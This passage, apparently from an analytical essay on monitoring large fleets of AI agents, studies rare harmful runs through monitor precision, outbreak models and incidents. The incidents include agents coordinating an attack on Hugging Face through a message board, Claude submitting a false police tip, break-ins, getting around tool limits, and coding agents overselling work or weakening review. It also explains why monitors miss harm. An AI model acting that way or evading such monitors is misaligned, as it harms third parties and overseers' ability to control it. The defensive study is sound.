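For s = 0.1, this is 0.53 with ten posts a day and 0.999 with 10,000. Moltbook grew to tens of thousands of posts a day within its first weeks, so the averages would have become more alike even if no agent had read another's posts.

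Li and colleagues found little sign that agents influenced one another. Agents' later posts were no closer to the platform's average than their earlier ones. Agents did not shift towards the kinds of posts that had earned them upvotes, and commenting on a post did not make an agent's next posts more like it. However, *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites another analysis in which agents did shift towards content that received upvotes.

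The larger difficulty is knowing how much of this behaviour comes from the agents themselves. Li and colleagues write that no human users take part in the interaction, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people controlling the platform's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. The platform had no way to check that an account acted autonomously. Only about 185,000 accounts posted or commented in the first eight months.

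The timing of activity suggests both human and automatic control. Half of the posts that received a comment got the first one within about 34 seconds, which suggests that software wrote many of those comments. But activity peaked during American and European business hours, which Brach and colleagues take as a sign that people often triggered the posts.

Human steering makes Moltbook weak evidence about how autonomous agents influence one another. Agents may have stayed diverse because their owners gave them different instructions, and may have failed to adapt because those instructions never changed. Human steering matters less to someone monitoring a fleet of agents, because the operators of ordinary deployments also write instructions and start runs.

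Some patterns on Moltbook were stable enough to use in forecasts. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gets new comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Posts from seven different months followed nearly the same curve, even though the number of active agents fell by more than 90%. But the curve describes a typical post and doesn't identify the few that attract long discussions.

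Some agents published passwords, access keys and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets on a site that anyone could read. Here too, the averages looked harmless. Two thirds of the posts that Brach and colleagues analysed were neutral in tone, and most of the rest were positive.

### The right total from the wrong behaviour

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers already had data on people playing the same game, a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the earlier experiment, people played repeatedly with their neighbours in a network. The researchers gave nine open models the same rules, payoffs and networks.

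The selected model reproduced the human totals well, with cooperation falling at first and then levelling off. But the agents differed from one another less than people did, and they did not respond to their neighbours' actions the way people did. Replacing some of the agents with ones that acted at random brought the results closer to the human data in some respects but did not correct the decision rules. The match on totals is also less surprising because the model was selected from nine.

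A model that matches a group's overall behaviour but has the wrong rules for how individuals act can still forecast well as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose 60% of people cooperate because they copy their neighbours, while 60% of the agents simulating them cooperate whatever their neighbours do. If a few defectors join each group, cooperation may collapse among the people but hardly change among the agents. Similarly, if a developer checks only that simulated agents cause harm at the right rate, testing a safeguard on them may give misleading results.

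### How one run can start a large outbreak

Mean-field models describe spread well once many agents are involved, but chance matters much more when only one agent has picked up a bad habit. A branching process describes this early stage, when most of the population has not yet encountered the habit. The first agent passes it to some number of others, and each of them passes it on in turn.

Suppose each agent passes the habit to 1.5 others on average. The expected number of new cases then grows by half in every round, but the outbreak can still die out. Let q be the chance that it does. If the first agent passes the habit to three others, all three branches must die out, which has a chance of q³. Averaging over the possible numbers of transmissions gives an equation for q. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes chance variation among agents that are equally likely to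 pass the habit on, the equation is

q = e^(−1.5 × (1 − q)), which gives q ≈ 42%.

Transmission is often far less even. In 2005, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues studied this for infectious diseases with a negative binomial distribution, in which a parameter k measures how evenly cases transmit. A small k means that most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. For k = 0.1, the equation becomes

q = [1 + 15 × (1 − q)]^(−0.1), which gives q ≈ 93%.

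| | Poisson | Negative binomial, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of onward transmissions | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agents that pass the habit to nobody | 22% | 76% |
| Agents that pass it to ten or more others | almost 0% | 5% |
| Outbreaks that die out | 42% | 93% |
| Chance that at least one of ten separate outbreaks survives | 99.98% | 50% |

In the uneven case, the 5% of agents that pass the habit to ten or more others account for about 60% of all transmissions. Outbreaks survive less often than in the even case, but because the average growth is the same, the surviving ones eventually become almost nine times as large. A developer that sees nine outbreaks die out might conclude that the habit doesn't spread, even though the tenth could reach much of the fleet.

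The average of 1.5 therefore doesn't determine how likely a large outbreak is or how large it will be. The developer also needs to know how unequal the agents' influence is. An agent that writes instructions for 200 others deserves closer monitoring than one whose output nobody reads, even if both are equally likely to make a mistake.

### How participation spread in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of harmful behaviour spreading between agents. On 8 July, OpenAI started security tests with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, and about 700 of those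 joined the attack.

One agent started the main board that evening, asking for help with a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. More joined as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, the great majority of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

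Influence was very uneven. About ten hours after the board started, another agent arrived and became a coordinator. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Because the sample is small, the share of all runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

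A branching process fits this history only loosely, because an agent that writes to a shared board reaches every agent that reads it. The number of participants therefore depended heavily on how many agents OpenAI had running. The board made separate runs more like the well-mixed population of a mean-field model, in which any member can influence any other. Copies of one model can fail together because they share weights, and reading the same messages gave these agents another reason to do so.

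Agents also did things together that they could not have done alone. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A harm rate measured on properly isolated agents would therefore have been too low for agents that could communicate, no matter how many runs were measured.

Other agents had done much the same as the one that started the board, so the outcome did not depend on that agent alone. Another board had appeared about five hours earlier but was used far less. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, others found such notes and began leaving their own, and these grew into an earlier message board. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the new boards appeared a day later.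 The research agents that created them had been trained while the earlier board existed.

By July, there was good reason to expect that agents with impossible tasks and some means of communication would form another board. OpenAI's staff had linked unusual network activity to an improvised message board on 27 June, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. It would have been much harder to predict which agent would start the board that grew, or that 700 agents would join an attack rather than 50.

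A different fleet summary might still have given a warning. The attack began on 11 July, more than two days after the first message on the main board. A daily count of supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages should have been zero, but would have been above 50 on the first night.

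## Why singling out the harmful run is hard

OpenAI could have stopped its whole security test as soon as it saw supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages, because no customer depended on the results. In an ordinary fleet nearly every run is useful, so the developer has to find the harmful run and leave the others alone. The developer can try to find that run before it starts, while it is running, or afterwards in the records.

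A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how much a developer knows at each of these times. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one run landed on a page about an unsolved homicide that had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, and submitted the form. The page contained no description. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms.

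Before the run, nobody could have known that it would reach this page, because the choice of page was random. During the run, a single action caused the harm, so a monitor would have had to interpret the page and the text in the form before the model submitted the form. Afterwards, Anthropic could look for the run in its records, but it didn't find the run until 28 September, 72 days later, according to TechCrunch reporting that Bot Mutiny cites.

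### What rarity does to a good monitor

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. Someone who receives a flag mostly wants to know the monitor's precision, which is the share of flagged runs that are in fact harmful. If h is the harm rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = h × s / [h × s + (1 − h) × f].

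If a monitor flagged all seven harmful runs among Anthropic's 481 million transcripts and only 0.1% of the others, it would raise about 481,000 false alarms. Its precision would be about 0.0015%, so a reviewer would have to read about 69,000 flagged transcripts for each harmful one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 69 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 200 million harmless test runs with no false alarms.

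The same monitor would work well for more common problems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to look for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents: overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, and weakening the review of the agent's work without permission. Severe cases of each made up almost 2% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset, but 0.1% and 0% respectively in sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study.

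This table shows the precision of a monitor with perfect sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate in four collections of runs:

| Runs monitored | Harm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat sessions (severe weakening of review) | 1.9% | 95% |
| Transluce's own sessions (severe overselling) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Anthropic's security tests with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 | 4% |
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 1 in 69 million | 0.0015% |

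Rare behavior is also hard to measure, as the rate for Transluce's sessions shows. A judge with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would report overselling in about 0.1% of sessions even if no agent oversold anything. Zhang took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, but that figure comes from only a handful of sessions.

Knowing the circumstances in which harm arises can help more than a better monitor. With the same monitor, limiting the search to security tests with possible internet access raises precision from 0.0015% to 4%, though it excludes one of the seven harmful runs.

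A monitor that works during a run also has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it checks each of the bank agent's 400 actions separately, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. It would then interrupt 33% of harmless runs at least once. To interrupt only 0.1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 400,000 per action.

In return, the warning may come in time to prevent the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox during the run. The time available to such a monitor varies greatly. Mythos 5 settled on its plan to publish malicious code around action 67 and first published it around action 1,400, so a monitor that detected the plan would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to stop it. In the case of the homicide tip, a monitor would have had one action.

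### Adding a second stage

Developers reduce false alarms by running a monitor that uses little compute, then having a slower, more careful one check what it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The first uses the least compute and consists of probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs. The next three are an AI reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

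Suppose a second monitor, also with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, checks the 481,000 false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. About 481 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 0.0015% to 1.4%. A third such monitor would leave about half a false alarm on average and raise precision to around 94%. Each monitor can also miss harmful runs. If all three had a sensitivity of 90%, only about five of the seven harmful runs would be flagged by all three.

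Independence here means that a harmless run flagged by one monitor is no more likely than other harmless runs to be flagged by the next. This is rarely true. A permitted hacking exercise contains many of the same commands as a real attack, so it may look like one to any monitor. If a tenth of the original false alarms were of this kind and every monitor flagged them, about 48,500 false alarms would remain after the second stage, and the precision would be 0.014% instead of 1.4%. A third stage would still leave 48,100. The developer would need different information, such as a list of permitted exercises, rather than another monitor reading the same transcripts.

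Monitors can also miss the same harmful runs. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. If an agent wrongly concludes that an action is harmless, a monitor that accepts its reasoning will miss the harm too. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not notice its AI readers lying, but it could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading.

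### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic began its first search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The evidence had been in the company's records for up to three months before anyone had a reason to look for it.

The company relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. The agents covered about 141,000 transcripts, but the batch with the fourth incident was not among them, so even a perfect reader would have missed it. The sensitivity of a search is therefore the share of harmful runs that are in the collection multiplied by the share of those that the reader recognises. Testing the reader measures only the second share.

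The first pass of the wider search looked for internet access rather than harm, so it didn't require working out what the agent was doing. It narrowed the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for Claude to review. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still have produced about 9,200 false alarms among those.

The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe, but this is limited evidence that it was thorough. A search that recognised only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that the search misses half of them. The four were also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. If an agent had caused harm through an internal system without leaving a trace of internet access, its transcript would never have reached Claude.

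But the search does make it unlikely that many similar incidents remain. If the collection had contained ten more, and the search had an independent 47% chance of recognising each, it would have missed all ten only about 0.2% of the time. This estimate also depends on independence, since the search could miss ten incidents of an unfamiliar kind for the same reason.

The number of runs that count as harmful also depends on where the developer sets the threshold for severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups milder cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers these actions significantly less severe than the break-ins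 and says they had minimal real-world impact.

When Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the recorded break-ins, the results were mixed.

### Late discovery and the cost of review

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The people affected by such runs don't necessarily notice them sooner. By its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first search, and neither had detected the intrusion. According to the Philadelphia police, the homicide tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

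Delay does the most harm when the cause is still active. If the developer of fleet B took 72 days to find the faulty permission setting, as long as Anthropic took with the homicide tip, there would be about 240 harmful runs by then. A fast search can't undo the damage from the run it finds, but it lets the developer fix the cause before more runs do harm.

Careful review is expensive even when AI does most of the reading. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a model), which OpenAI provided free, during its six days investigating the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, at about $308 each. At that price, reviewing 481,000 false alarms would cost $148 million, and reviewing the 481 left after an independent second stage would cost $148,000.

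Most runs would cost far less to review, because many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long and the credits also paid for experiments and for analysing the agents' message board. But the cost of the credits doesn't include the time of the human investigators, who had to check the results. The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and made errors that METR didn't catch for some time. METR expects that other errors remain.

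### The ceiling set by chance

Suppose money were no object and the developer knew the exact harm probability p of every run before it started. It still couldn't name the harmful runs. Let Y be 1 if a run causes harm and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y across the fleet splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + the mean of p(1 − p).

Var(p) is the variation between circumstances, which the developer could in principle learn. The mean of p(1 − p) is the variation due to chance that remains within each set of circumstances. The two add up to the total variance. Var(p) is the mean of p² minus p̄², and the mean of p(1 − p) is p̄ minus the mean of p², so their sum is p̄ − p̄², or p̄(1 − p̄), the variance formula given earlier.

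In fleet B, p̄ is one in a million and the mean of p² is one in a hundred million. Var(p) is therefore about 0.00000001 and Var(Y) is about 0.000001, so knowing every run's p explains only about 1% of the variance in Y. In fleet A, knowing p explains none of the variance because every run has the same p.

Knowing p in fleet B lets a developer cover all the harm by monitoring only the 100 dangerous deployments, which account for 0.01% of the runs, even though this measure makes that knowledge seem almost useless. The developer can perfectly predict the circumstances in which harm occurs but not which runs will cause it, because each run in those deployments has a 99% chance of being harmless.

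When harm is rare, the share of the variance that p explains is almost equal to the average p of the harmful runs. For p to explain half the variance, those runs would have to come from circumstances in which harm occurs, on average, about half the time. Such circumstances do exist. For example, severe harm occurred in 82% of Mythos 5's runs in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise.

The limit on a monitor's precision also changes during a run. Among many flagged runs, the share that cause harm will be close to their average p, so precision can't stay above the highest p that the monitor's information supports. In the earlier example of an agent that may come across an exposed password, this limit is 0.08% at the start of the run and 80% once the agent has found the password. The developer can predict harm much better by waiting, but then has less time to act.

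A developer could remove some of the chance by fixing in advance the random numbers a model uses to pick its words. But the developer would still have to run the agent to learn what happens, and websites and other systems might respond differently the next time.

Reviewers could have foreseen the kind of accident behind the homicide tip, but not which run would cause it. They might have noticed from the instructions that an agent free to submit forms on random web pages will eventually submit one it shouldn't. If 1 page in 100,000 had such a form, a million runs on one page each would reach about ten of them. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That measure doesn't depend on knowing which run will go wrong.

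### The same arithmetic in suicide prediction

Researchers who try to predict suicide from health records have faced this problem for years. In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed prediction models from five countries. According to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, most of the models had good overall accuracy (0.80 or more) but a precision of 0.01 or less, so at least 99 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied.

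Both results can be true because they measure different things. The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, in this case the chance that a randomly chosen person who later attempts suicide has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on how rare suicide is. If a developer ranked fleet B's runs by their true p, the ranking would have an AUC of 0.99995, but only 1% of the runs at the top would cause harm.

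Later models have the same difficulty. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested a model on American veterans who had recently left hospital, a group at unusually high risk. The 5% of patients with the highest scores included 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days, nine times as many as a random 5% would. But only 1.6% of the flagged patients died by suicide in that time. For suicide within seven days, the figure was about 0.2%.

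Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, which makes higher precision possible. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* tested models that predict attempts in the 90 days after a mental health visit. The best model had an AUC of 0.858. Of the patients it ranked in the top 1% for risk, 11.1% made an attempt, and they accounted for 18% of all attempts. For a much simpler model, the figures were 10.4% and 16%, so the additional detail hardly helped. This may mean that the remaining variation is mostly chance, or that health records leave out the events that matter most, such as a sudden loss.

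Agents are easier to study than patients in this respect. A developer can log an agent's every action and, with some models, the written reasoning behind it, while a doctor with a patient's records usually can't see what happened in the days before an attempt. The developer can also pause a run, or repeat it in a simulation to estimate p.

### When an imprecise flag is still useful

Acting on flags can be worthwhile even if most of them are wrong, as long as the response is cheap. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of a prediction model for American primary care. The model would wrongly flag about 5% of patients who are not going to attempt suicide. Helping flagged patients make a safety plan and following up by telephone would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of them would otherwise attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% would otherwise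 die by suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%.

The model for veterans had a precision above 0.07% over every period from seven to 180 days, and above 0.2% for all but the shortest. This comparison is rough because the 0.07% and 0.2% thresholds come from a different group of patients and may cover different periods. OxMIS is a tool that estimates the probability of suicide in people with severe mental illness. Another analysis found that giving extra care to patients whose OxMIS estimate is above 1% could save money in England and slightly improve health.

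The same reasoning applies to agents. Let C be the cost of responding to one flag, L the cost of a harmful run, and e the share of flagged harmful runs in which the response prevents the harm. Responding is worthwhile if precision × e × L is greater than C, or

precision > C / (e × L).

Suppose a harmful run costs $1 million and the response prevents the harm 80% of the time. If the response is to pause the run and ask the operator for confirmation, which costs $1 in lost time, the precision threshold is 0.000125%. The monitor with a precision of 0.0015% is well above that. Responding to its 481,000 flags would cost $481,000 and prevent an average of 5.6 harmful runs, saving $5.6 million. If the response is a review at METR's $308 per transcript, the threshold rises to 0.0385%. The single monitor would be below that, but two independent stages, with a precision of 1.4%, would be above it.

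This calculation assumes that e is fixed, but e probably falls as false alarms accumulate. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* warns of "alarm fatigue" among doctors, and an operator who has approved thousands of harmless pauses may well approve the harmful one without reading it. If this cut the share of harm prevented from 80% to 6%, the pauses would prevent about $420,000 of damage, which would no longer cover their $481,000 cost.
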